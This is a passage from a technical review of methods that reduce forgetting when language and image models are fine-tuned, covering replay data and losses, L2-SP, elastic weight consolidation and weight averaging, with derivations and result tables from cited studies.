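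Thede and colleagues also propose a method that does not require choosing the replay fraction in advance. At each step, it scores a pool of old and new passages. An old passage's score is how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. A new passage's score is how far the model's loss on it exceeds that of a specialist, a copy trained only on the new text. The highest-scoring passages, old or new, fill the batch. There is no replay at the start, because the model has forgotten nothing yet, but by the end replay makes up 19 to 32% of each batch. In the German run, the method drew the kinds of text the model was forgetting fastest at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool.

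On legal text the method averaged 21% replay, with a loss of 0.967 on new text and a 0.071 rise in loss on old text. It forgot far less than a fixed 10% replay did, which is the comparison the paper features, but it was only slightly better than a fixed 20%. Each result comes from a single run, and Thede and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. The German result is clearer, because the method forgot about as much as a fixed 32% did and learned noticeably more (a loss of 1.788 against 1.813). The main advantage is that nobody has to search for the right fraction. But someone has to train the specialist, and the model has to score two passages for each one it trains on.

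### Letting the model write its own replay text

A model's own output can replace unpublished pretraining data in replay, because the model has learned to imitate those data. But a representative sample is hard to get from a chat model. Developers usually train chat models only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so the models may be bad at writing users' questions, and handwritten questions may miss much of what a model knows.

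Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, get around this by giving the model only the start token, which opens every pretraining document. From that token, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, writes what looks like pretraining text. Its first three samples began with the title of a randomised trial, an account of the origins of Cinderella and some lines of Python. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) had already used unprompted samples for the same purpose. Samples from one reasoning model often included "Wait", although there was no question to reason about, so unprompted samples can also reflect training done after pretraining.

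### Two losses on the same text

Whatever the source of the replay text, training minimises the loss on the new task plus λ times a replay loss, where λ sets the strength. One option for the replay loss is ordinary next-token prediction. At each position t of a replayed text z it is

−log p(z_t | z_<t),

where p is the model in training and z_<t is everything before position t. The other option compares the model's whole prediction at that position with the prediction of the initial model, p₀:

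Σ_v p₀(v | z_<t) log[p₀(v | z_<t) / p(v | z_<t)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the forward KL.

Suppose the replayed text continues with "lorry", and the initial model gives "lorry" a probability of 10% and "truck" 70%. Next-token training pushes the probability of "lorry" toward 100%. The KL loss is zero as long as the model keeps all its old probabilities, and it grows if they change. It uses the replayed text only to supply contexts in which the model's predictions should stay the same.

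If the initial model wrote the text, the next-token loss and the KL loss have the same gradient on average, because the model would have written "lorry" 10% of the time and "truck" 70% of the time, matching its probabilities. The next-token gradient is noisier, because each sample favors only the word that was written, while the KL loss uses all the probabilities at once. This noise averages out only over many samples. However, next-token training no longer needs the initial model once it has the samples, whereas the KL loss needs the initial model's probabilities.

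This form of replay therefore contains a KL penalty, but the penalty is a forward KL computed on old text, whereas the usual RLHF penalty is a reverse KL computed on the policy's responses to the training prompts. A forward KL heavily penalizes a model when it stops doing something it used to do, which is largely what forgetting is.

The choice of loss matters most when the replay text comes from another source. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. For replay, they used either the model's own start-token samples or pretraining text from Olmo 3, because Meta hasn't released Llama's data. With the KL loss, both kinds of text removed almost all the forgetting. With next-token training, the Olmo text caused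 more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. They think this is probably because the model had to learn two new distributions instead of one. The experiment covers only one billion-parameter model, but it gives a clear reason not to assume that general text from another source will work as replay.

### Replaying the right contexts

The Verilog experiment used multiple-choice tests, which can miss a lot of damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on short question-and-answer pairs about either energy and engineering or biomedicine. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MMLU, a knowledge test they scored only by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and by 45 points on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions about its form. The models had started answering everything as briefly as their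 training data did. When asked to write a friend a letter in lower case urging them to vote, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

They then compared several kinds of replay text. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in score across five tests, with gains counted as zero.

| Text in the replay loss | Replay loss | Change on IFEval (points) | Forgetting (points) | New facts gained (points) |
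|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | none | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new question-and-answer pairs | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Start-token samples | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | next-token | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers to them | next-token | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers to them | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

In the second row, holding the model close to its old predictions on the new material did almost nothing to preserve its behaviour elsewhere, though this row also had only about a tenth as many positions to compare. The RLHF penalty has the same weakness. Start-token samples helped a lot, but the model's own answers to general instructions worked better with the same number of tokens. Replay needs to train the model to act as an assistant, and text with no user in it does little of that. Once the replay data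 came from the model's own answers, the choice of loss hardly mattered, as expected from the losses' equal average gradients.

For a small weight change δ, Shi and colleagues derive that the KL replay loss is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H measures how strongly each direction of change alters the predictions, averaged over the replayed contexts. The choice of contexts matters so much because a direction that alters none of the predictions on them adds nothing to the loss, even if it changes the model's behavior on other contexts.

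The same limit applies to their own method. The tests resemble the replayed instructions, which covered instruction following, academic questions, maths, code and translation. No test checks whether the method preserves anything outside that list, such as refusing dangerous requests. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* mentions that generated replay has the practical advantage of letting developers target the abilities they want to keep, but they have to know which abilities those are.

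The loss on substitute text can also be a misleading measure of how much a model has forgotten. Thede and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data of Qwen3.5-9B, so they replayed Nemotron's instead. In the German runs, their adaptive method raised the loss on this substitute text by 0.028 nats, compared with 0.035 for fixed replay at 17%. But the adaptive method lost more on the benchmarks, 6.1 points against 5.2, with the clearest gap in reasoning and maths.

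### A model with no room left

Even ideal replay text can't help if the model has no spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model of 6 million parameters. They pretrained two models of this size on a mix of English and Spanish, one at 20 tokens per parameter, a standard compute-optimal ratio, and the other at 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL loss on self-generated text.

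The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and changing the strength of the replay loss just shifted the balance between the two. In further runs with weak replay, every model reached a set target for Spanish, but with severe forgetting. With strong replay, the small and heavily trained models never reached the target, even after 100 passes through the data.

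This could matter in practice, because developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one for a very long time. Marek and colleagues mention ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But it's hard to say which real models have no spare capacity. Most of their experiments used models of 46 million parameters or fewer, and they inferred capacity from size and pretraining loss without measuring it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct evidently had enough capacity left to learn Verilog. Model size also mattered less than replay in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

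Larger models do not forget less in every experiment. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. One possible reason is that the larger models had more to forget.

When a model has spare capacity, replay may make up for some of the extra training time it requires. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more steps. Marek and colleagues found, again with very small models, that replay allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting, so the models reached the same loss on Spanish in less time.

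### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the new task rather than reduce it. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in total, mostly general web text, with 4 million tokens from a target domain available for the final stage. The target domains were maths (FineMath), code (StarCoder) and instruction following (Flan). They varied the share of web text in the final stage and shortened the first stage to keep total training the same. The comparison run had no replay, and they tuned its learning rate and its number of passes through the target data.

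They express the results as data efficiency. A gain of 1.5 times means training without replay would need 1.5 times as much target data to reach the same loss. They measure this for ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the learning rate and the optimiser, and for "mid-training", which places the target data at the end of a single continuous run.

| Target domain | Gain in fine-tuning | Gain in mid-training |
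|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.06× |
| Maths | 1.49× | 1.85× |
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× |

In the caption of the paper's opening diagram, the two highest figures are for maths, but in the detailed results they are for instruction following. For mid-training, a later calculation confirms the detailed results. Kotha and Liang say that replay alone achieves 67.4% of the best possible gain for maths on a logarithmic scale, where the best schedule they found reached 2.49 times. That percentage is correct if the maths figure for replay alone is 1.85, but not if it is 2.06.

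The best schedules for maths and instruction following also moved some target data into the first stage. Replay helped less once the first stage included target data. In the code experiment, it no longer helped when three-quarters of the target data had gone into the first stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* finds that the benefit of including a domain's data early in pretraining persists at every level of replay. Replay is therefore most useful when the new domain was rare in pretraining and the pretraining can't be changed.

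Two experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama models tested that advice. The first fine-tuned a chat model on recorded demonstrations of people using websites. Its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data raised this by up to 4.5 points, more than replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset did. The second trained on 200 million tokens of Basque and replayed general web text as a stand-in for Llama's own data. Accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning rose by up to 2 points. Both gains are for the best of several replay fractions, so they are probably slightly overstated, although a wide range of fractions helped with Basque. Both experiments also used next-token training on substitute text, the combination that backfired with Verilog, but they measured success on the new task, whereas the Verilog experiment measured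 what the model forgot.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for why replay helps. One is that the loss jumps in the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay softens the jump or gives the model more time to recover. The other is that a large model overfits the noise in a small set of target data, and old data dilutes that noise. They illustrate the overfitting with a linear regression in 400 dimensions, which first learns from plentiful old data and then fits a correction to a small amount of new data. If there are fewer new points than dimensions, the correction can make the model worse, and replay prevents much of the harm.

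In the same regression, however, a penalty on the size of the correction worked considerably better than replay. Kotha and Liang treated weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero, as the natural equivalent for a language model, but it helped very little. The regression penalty pulled the solution toward what the model had learned from the old data, so the closer equivalent in a language model would be a pull toward the initial weights.

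## Penalising distance from the initial weights

A pull toward the initial weights needs no old data. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, named the simplest version L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It adds to the training loss

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

which is λ/2 times the sum of every weight's squared change since fine-tuning began. The gradient is λ(θ − θ₀), so each update pulls a weight back in proportion to how far it has moved. Unlike a KL penalty, the pull does not depend on the training prompts. It limits change in the weights a model uses for French even if no prompt contains any French.

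Ordinary weight decay, which is standard in fine-tuning, uses the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² and pulls weights toward zero. Suppose a weight started at 0.80 and is now 0.81. L2-SP pulls it down with a force of 0.01λ, and weight decay with a force of 0.81λ. L2-SP stops pulling at 0.80, but weight decay continues, and nothing opposes it if the new task doesn't use that weight. Weight decay can therefore cause drift itself. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which fine-tuned networks on only part of an image, weight decay increased forgetting, probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the rest of the image.

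Li and colleagues calculated that L2-SP adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step for ResNet-101, an image classifier. It requires a stored copy of θ₀, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Unlike a KL penalty's reference model, this copy never has to process any text. LoRA doesn't need the copy, because its add-on initially contributes nothing, so ordinary weight decay on the add-on pulls the whole model toward θ₀.

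### What Adam does to the pull

With plain gradient descent, it makes no difference whether the penalty is part of the loss or a separate step after each update. With Adam, the usual kind of optimiser for language models, it does. Adam divides each weight's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides its pull as well, and the update is roughly

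−η[g + λ(θ − θ₀)]/√v,

where g is the gradient of the task loss and η is the learning rate. Take two weights that have moved equally far, one with gradients of about 1 and the other with gradients of about 0.01. The penalty pulls the first one back 100 times more slowly.

AdamW, a variant of Adam, takes weight decay out of the loss and applies it separately. The same change to L2-SP gives

−ηg/√v − ηλ(θ − θ₀),

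which pulls both weights back at the same speed. AdamW's built-in setting still decays toward zero, so the trainer has to change the target.

The two versions also converge to different weights. When the penalty is in the loss, dividing by √v changes the speed of training but not where it settles, which is where g + λ(θ − θ₀) is zero. With a separate step, training settles where g + λ√v(θ − θ₀) is zero, as if each weight had its own penalty strength λ√v. This version therefore penalises drift more strongly for weights with large gradients, so a value of λ that works in one version is a poor guide to the other.

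### Which changes it holds back

Consider a single weight, and suppose the new task's loss is (h/2)(θ − θ*)². Here θ* is the best value for the task, and the curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The penalised loss is lowest where the two gradients cancel,

h(θ − θ*) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0,

which rearranges to

θ = θ₀ + [h/(h + λ)](θ* − θ₀).

With λ = 1, the weight moves 91% of the way to θ* if h is 10, but only 9% if h is 0.1. The penalty therefore mostly limits changes that matter little to the new task. If θ* is one unit away, the penalty leaves the task loss 0.041 above its minimum in both cases. That is less than 1% of the possible improvement when h is 10, and 83% when h is 0.1, although the possible improvement is then very small.

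Li and colleagues show that this fraction also applies along each principal direction of curvature in a network with many weights, as long as the loss is close to quadratic. Averaging the trained weights with θ₀ instead shortens the movement by the same proportion in every direction.

Stopping early has a similar effect without a penalty, because gradient descent moves quickly along steep directions and slowly along shallow ones. By the time it has covered 10% of the distance along a direction with h = 0.1, it has covered practically all of it along one with h = 10. Testing L2-SP fairly therefore requires a comparison run without the penalty, with a well-chosen learning rate and length, to avoid crediting the penalty with effects that a shorter run would also have produced.

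The formula doesn't measure how much the old abilities depend on a weight. If h is large, the weight moves most of the way to θ*, even if the model's ability in French depends on that weight.

### From weight distance to output divergence

Let p₀ be the initial model's output probabilities and p the probabilities after a small weight change Δ = θ − θ₀. The forward KL is the average of log p₀(z) − log p(z) over outputs z that the initial model would write. Expanding log p(z) to second order around θ₀ gives

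KL(p₀‖p) ≈ −E[∇log p₀(z)]ᵀΔ − ½ΔᵀE[∇²log p₀(z)]Δ.

The first term is zero. Probabilities always sum to one, so any change that raises some of them must lower others, and the average slope of log p₀ is zero. Differentiating that fact once more shows that −E[∇²log p₀] equals E[∇log p₀ ∇log p₀ᵀ], which is the Fisher information F. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

For a single weight, F is the average squared slope of the log-probability. Suppose one weight has an F of 10 and another an F of 0.01, and each moves by 0.1. L2-SP penalises both moves equally because they add the same amount to the weight distance, but the first contributes 0.05 nats of divergence and the second 0.00005. The rescaled ReLU network described earlier is an extreme case, since its weights move a long way along a path where F is zero.

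F is an average over contexts, so it depends on the text used to measure it. When F is measured on the training prompts, ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the usual KL penalty and, like that penalty, can miss drift on other kinds of text. When F is measured on old text, ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates replay with a KL loss, for which Shi and colleagues derived an expression of the same form.

### Elastic weight consolidation

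James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It charges more for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Before fine-tuning, the trainer runs the initial model on a sample of old data, computes the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight, squares it and averages the squares over the sample. This average is Fᵢ, and once it is computed, fine-tuning doesn't need the old data. In the one-weight example, the fraction becomes h/(h + λF). With h = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with F = 0.1 moves 99% of the way to θ*, and one with F = 100 moves 9%.

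*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method in Bayesian terms. The old data give a distribution over the weights, which becomes the prior for the new task. EWC approximates that prior with a Gaussian centred on θ₀ that is narrower for weights with larger F. L2-SP corresponds to a Gaussian with the same width for every weight.

EWC normally keeps only the diagonal of F, because the full matrix for an 8-billion-parameter model would have 64 quintillion entries. The diagonal ignores interactions between weights. If an output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but EWC still penalises it. Raising both by that amount causes twice the divergence that the diagonal predicts.

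Estimating F also requires choosing the old data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used the questions in MMLU, while *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used 100 batches of general pretraining text and tried values of λ from 1,000 to 40,000. Both used the "empirical" Fisher, which takes the gradient for the answer or token in the data instead of averaging over the model's own predictions. It estimates F well only where the model's probabilities match the data.

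### The original results, on images

Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on Places 365, a collection of scenes. The new training data covered 67 kinds of indoor scene, 120 breeds of dog, and the everyday objects in Caltech 256, with 30 to 100 images per category. They gave each network a new final layer and decayed its weights toward zero in every run. To measure forgetting, they put the original final layer back and retested the network on its old task. They averaged accuracy on the new task over five runs.

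| New task | Accuracy: weight decay | Accuracy: L2-SP | Accuracy: Fisher-weighted | Old-task drop: weight decay | Old-task drop: L2-SP | Old-task drop: Fisher-weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dogs | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 images | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech, 60 images | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

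L2-SP removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the forgetting and also improved performance on the new task. Restraining the weights usually reduces new-task performance somewhat, but a network trained on so few images easily overfits, and staying near θ₀ limits overfitting as well as forgetting. On Caltech, L2-SP raised accuracy more with 30 images per category than with 60.

Weighting the penalty by F did not improve performance on the new task, so Li and colleagues recommended the simpler, unweighted version. The weighting slightly reduced forgetting, by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points in every row.

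### When the new domain is unlike the old one

Those new datasets all resemble the old ones. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning*, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison using models pre-trained on ImageNet, added four datasets, and tuned the settings equally thoroughly for both penalties. L2-SP lowered the error rate by 2.9 percentage points on dogs, 1.2 on indoor scenes and 0.5 on Caltech. On the added datasets, it lowered the rate by 0.5 points for cars, 0.4 for flowers and 0.2 for birds, but raised it by 0.3 for aircraft. The advantage mostly shrinks as the datasets become less similar to ImageNet, but Caltech is an exception because it is close to ImageNet and gained no more than cars did.

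They also doubt that L2-SP helps by keeping the weights close to θ₀. Their network uses batch normalisation, which makes the outputs insensitive to the overall scale of many weights. Shrinking those weights gives each update a larger effect, so weight decay effectively raises the learning rate, while L2-SP keeps it fairly steady. New tasks that resemble the old one do best with a low effective learning rate, which could explain part of L2-SP's benefit. In the best L2-SP run on dogs, the penalty term grew a great deal in the first few steps before levelling off, so the weights did not stay especially close to θ₀.

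Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, tested another network, Inception v4. Anchoring every transferred layer raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Caltech and by 1.0 point on a texture dataset, which they chose because it is very different from ImageNet. It lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on cars and 0.5 points on aircraft.

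Their measurements suggest an explanation for the texture result. They trained a classifier on the frozen ImageNet features and compared it with a network trained from scratch. The frozen features were more accurate on textures (74.6% against 66.8%) and Caltech (83.4% against 67.2%), but much less accurate on cars (64.2% against 92.7%) and aircraft (59.9% against 88.8%). So the anchor helped where the old features already suited the new task, whether or not the images looked alike. This is only a pattern across four datasets, and the texture results without the anchor varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Anchoring only the lower layers and letting the upper ones decay toward zero returned accuracy on cars and aircraft to about its level without the anchor.

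These two later papers measured accuracy on the new task, not how much the model forgot. Losing half a point of accuracy on aircraft could be a good trade for someone who wants to keep the model's old abilities.

### Language models: translation

The strongest evidence for EWC in language models comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English examples. The general score in the table averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. The control score measures whether the model follows instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender or length. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

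| Method | Translation (COMET) | General score | Control score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Selective decay toward θ₀ | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| EWC, F from general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, F from control examples | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |

With F measured on 10,000 general instructions, EWC cut the loss of general ability from 11.0 points to 1.7 without reducing translation quality. In the Arabic run, it cut the loss from 8.3 points to 0.7. Scholz and colleagues had first screened the methods on a 1-billion-parameter model, in 95 runs across three language pairs. For almost every setting of another method, some setting of EWC did better on both translation and general ability.

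EWC used information from general instructions, while the KL penalty acted only on translation data, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of penalising changes in weights rather than outputs. A KL penalty on the same general instructions would have been a closer match.

EWC barely improved the control score. When asked for a formal Spanish translation, the EWC model still used the informal "contigo". Measuring F on examples of the control tasks didn't help either, and it protected general ability less. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training keeps pushing on the same weights that these controls depend on. Both h and F would then be large in the fraction h/(h + λF), so the weight would still move most of the way. They did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this remains a hypothesis.

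Replaying 1,600 control examples and 800 general ones kept the control score at 67.0, but the score was 33.7 when the training prompts were worded differently from the test prompts. Much of the apparent retention was therefore memorised wording.

The selective decay in the table is Selective Projection Decay, which works inside Adam and pulls a block of weights toward θ₀ only when a test on the gradient indicates that the update is heading toward higher loss. Of the methods that used no control examples, it preserved the controls best, but it lost 0.2 COMET points. The study did not test a uniform pull, so this is its closest method to plain L2-SP.

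### Language models: facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from anchoring. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at about 93% early in training and fell to 78% as the model learned the new ones.

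| Method | Old facts kept (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay toward zero | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 penalty toward an early snapshot | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| EWC, much stronger | 86.9 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty toward an early snapshot | 90.8 | 93.4 |

The L2 anchor here was a copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning, once it had learned the question format, rather than θ₀. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to Qwen's pretraining data, so they estimated F from some of the known facts. They call the KL method self-distillation.

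To see why the weight penalties did so little, they taught the model invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. After 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the identifiers. In their simplified mathematical account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how similar its internal representations of the two names are. The size of the weight change depends on Bergadena's representation, not Milan's, so the L2 penalty is the same for a harmful update as for a harmless one. With the realistic names, a moderate L2 penalty left forgetting near 10 points, and a stronger one reduced it only by impairing learning. A full Fisher matrix measured on the old facts should in principle capture the overlap between representations,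 but keeping only its diagonal discards much of that information.

The KL penalty beat EWC here but lost to it in the translation study, probably because of the training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained on the same kind of questions as they tested, so a KL penalty on the training questions also limited changes to the model's answers about Milan. Translation prompts don't resemble a maths test, so a KL penalty on them probably did less to preserve the model's maths answers.

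### Other tests, and reinforcement learning

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on four tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 24.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 15.5% with the strongest EWC setting and 1.7% with LoRA. But average final accuracy was 67.0% with EWC and 59.3% with LoRA, so LoRA seems to have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The EWC runs used different random seeds. Raising λ from 100 to 5,000 lowered forgetting by only 0.9 points, though a larger λ might have done more.

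Pretraining also affects how well EWC works. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained 60-million-parameter models either with AdamW or with a method that looks for weights where the loss stays low after small changes to them. After fine-tuning on code with EWC, the models pretrained with the second method had the better trade-off curve. This would follow from ½ΔᵀFΔ if such pretraining makes F smaller, because the same movement in the weights would then change the outputs less.

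All these language-model results come from supervised training. For RLHF, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares L1 and L2 penalties toward θ₀ with other methods. Numerical precision may be an obstacle in reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, rounded away many of the small updates in their reinforcement-learning runs. Rounding could also erase the effect of a weak penalty toward θ₀ unless the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

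The experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues with digits and clothing also gives a reason to doubt Fisher-weighted distance. They measured F on the old task, as EWC does, but the weighted distance predicted forgetting no better than an unweighted matrix norm, and far worse than KL. They describe EWC as an approximation to minimising KL, but the approximation holds only for small weight changes, and their networks' weights may have changed too much.

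## Averaging with the initial model after training

Replay, weight anchoring and the KL penalty all act during training. A trainer can instead fine-tune without restraint and then move the finished weights part of the way back toward θ₀. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues developed this method for image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) and called it WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. Others have since tried it on language models, with much more mixed results.

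Suppose fine-tuning has produced the weights θ. The trainer picks a number α between 0 and 1 and computes

(1−α)θ₀ + αθ = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)

for every weight separately. A weight that started at 0.80 and ended at 0.90 becomes 0.85 at α = 0.5. The difference θ − θ₀ is called the task vector, so α is the share of the task vector that the model keeps. The trainer tests the averaged model on the new task and on old ones, repeats this for several values of α, and keeps the value with the best balance.

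Trying another α takes only another round of tests, whereas trying another β or λ means fine-tuning again. Training needs no second model in memory, and the averaged model is no larger or slower than the original. Averaging is even easier with LoRA, which changes a weight matrix from W₀ to W₀ + AB. As Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, averaging turns this into W₀ + αAB, so changing α means changing one multiplier.

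### Why averaged weights can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v outputs x both when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1. Averaging those two settings gives u = v = 0, and the network then outputs zero for every input.

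Large networks have the same problem. The order of their hidden units is arbitrary, so the same unit may have unrelated functions in two networks trained from different random starts. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging two such networks gave a classifier no better than chance. Fine-tuning probably avoids this because it starts from θ₀ and changes the weights too little to alter what most units do.

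Researchers call two models linearly mode-connected when the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. When the two models differ in accuracy, Wortsman and colleagues use a slightly different test:

accuracy at α ≥ (1−α) · (accuracy of θ₀) + α · (accuracy of θ).

We can achieve the right-hand side without averaging by sending each input to the fine-tuned model with probability α and to the initial model otherwise. An averaged model that passes the test is therefore at least as good as this random choice. Their averaged models passed at every α on all six image datasets in their main experiment, and at some values of α they beat both original models. This result is empirical, so other networks may not pass the test.

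Averaging outputs is a different operation. It runs both models on the same input and averages their scores for each possible answer. If the tiny network starts at u = v = 1 and ends at u = v = 2, its outputs are x and 4x. The average output is 2.5x, but the averaged weights are 1.5 each, which gives 2.25x. For a small task vector Δ = θ − θ₀, the gap between the two methods is roughly

½ α(1−α) ΔᵀHΔ,

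where H holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The gap shrinks quickly as the movement gets smaller, and it is zero if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.

Averaging the two models' scores is safer than averaging their weights. The usual classification loss is convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores never exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses. This bound does not hold for averaged weights, as the network that outputs zero shows. But averaging scores requires running both models on every input.

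### Half the gain for a quarter of the divergence

The previous section derived KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ for a small weight change Δ. The averaged model has moved by only αΔ, so its divergence from the initial model is about

½(αΔ)ᵀF(αΔ) = α² · ½ΔᵀFΔ.

If g is the slope of the average reward at θ₀, the reward gain is about α gᵀΔ. The gain is proportional to α and the divergence to α², so at α = 0.5 the model keeps about half the gain with about a quarter of the divergence.

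This assumes that reward rises at a steady rate along the path. If fine-tuning has reached the minimum of a quadratic loss, improvement is fastest at the start, and the averaged model keeps 1 − (1−α)² of the total improvement. The table gives both cases.

| α | Divergence | Gain, if reward rises steadily | Gain, if training reached the lowest loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
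| 0.7 | 49% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 90% | 99% |

Loss on old data can follow the same α² rule. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering what image models forget, expands the pretraining loss around θ₀. It assumes that the slope there is about zero, because pretraining has nearly minimised the loss, which leaves only a term in α². This assumption fits a chat model less well, because its θ₀ has already moved away from the minimum of the pretraining loss. The slope is therefore not zero, and part of the change in that loss is proportional to α.

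The rule is not a reason to prefer averaging to other restraints, because a KL penalty follows it too. When β is large, the exact solution given earlier yields a reward gain of about Var(r)/β and a divergence of about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. Doubling β therefore halves the gain and quarters the divergence. The terms this approximation leaves out determine whether averaging does better than a KL penalty, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment. A later section reports such comparisons for RLHF.

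The approximation fails when the weights have moved far. In the tiny network whose weights go from u = v = 1 to u = v = −1, the output is unchanged at α = 1 but is zero at α = 0.5.

It can also mislead when a skill is all or nothing. A model might have to write 50 tokens without an error to call a search engine. If it gets each token right 99% of the time, it completes the call 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The per-token probabilities may therefore change smoothly with α while the skill appears or disappears over a narrow range of α.

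### CLIP: better on the new task and the old ones

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then tested it on five datasets with many of the same categories but different pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection made in the same way as ImageNet, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet contains everyday objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older classifier got wrong.

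| Test | Initial model | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
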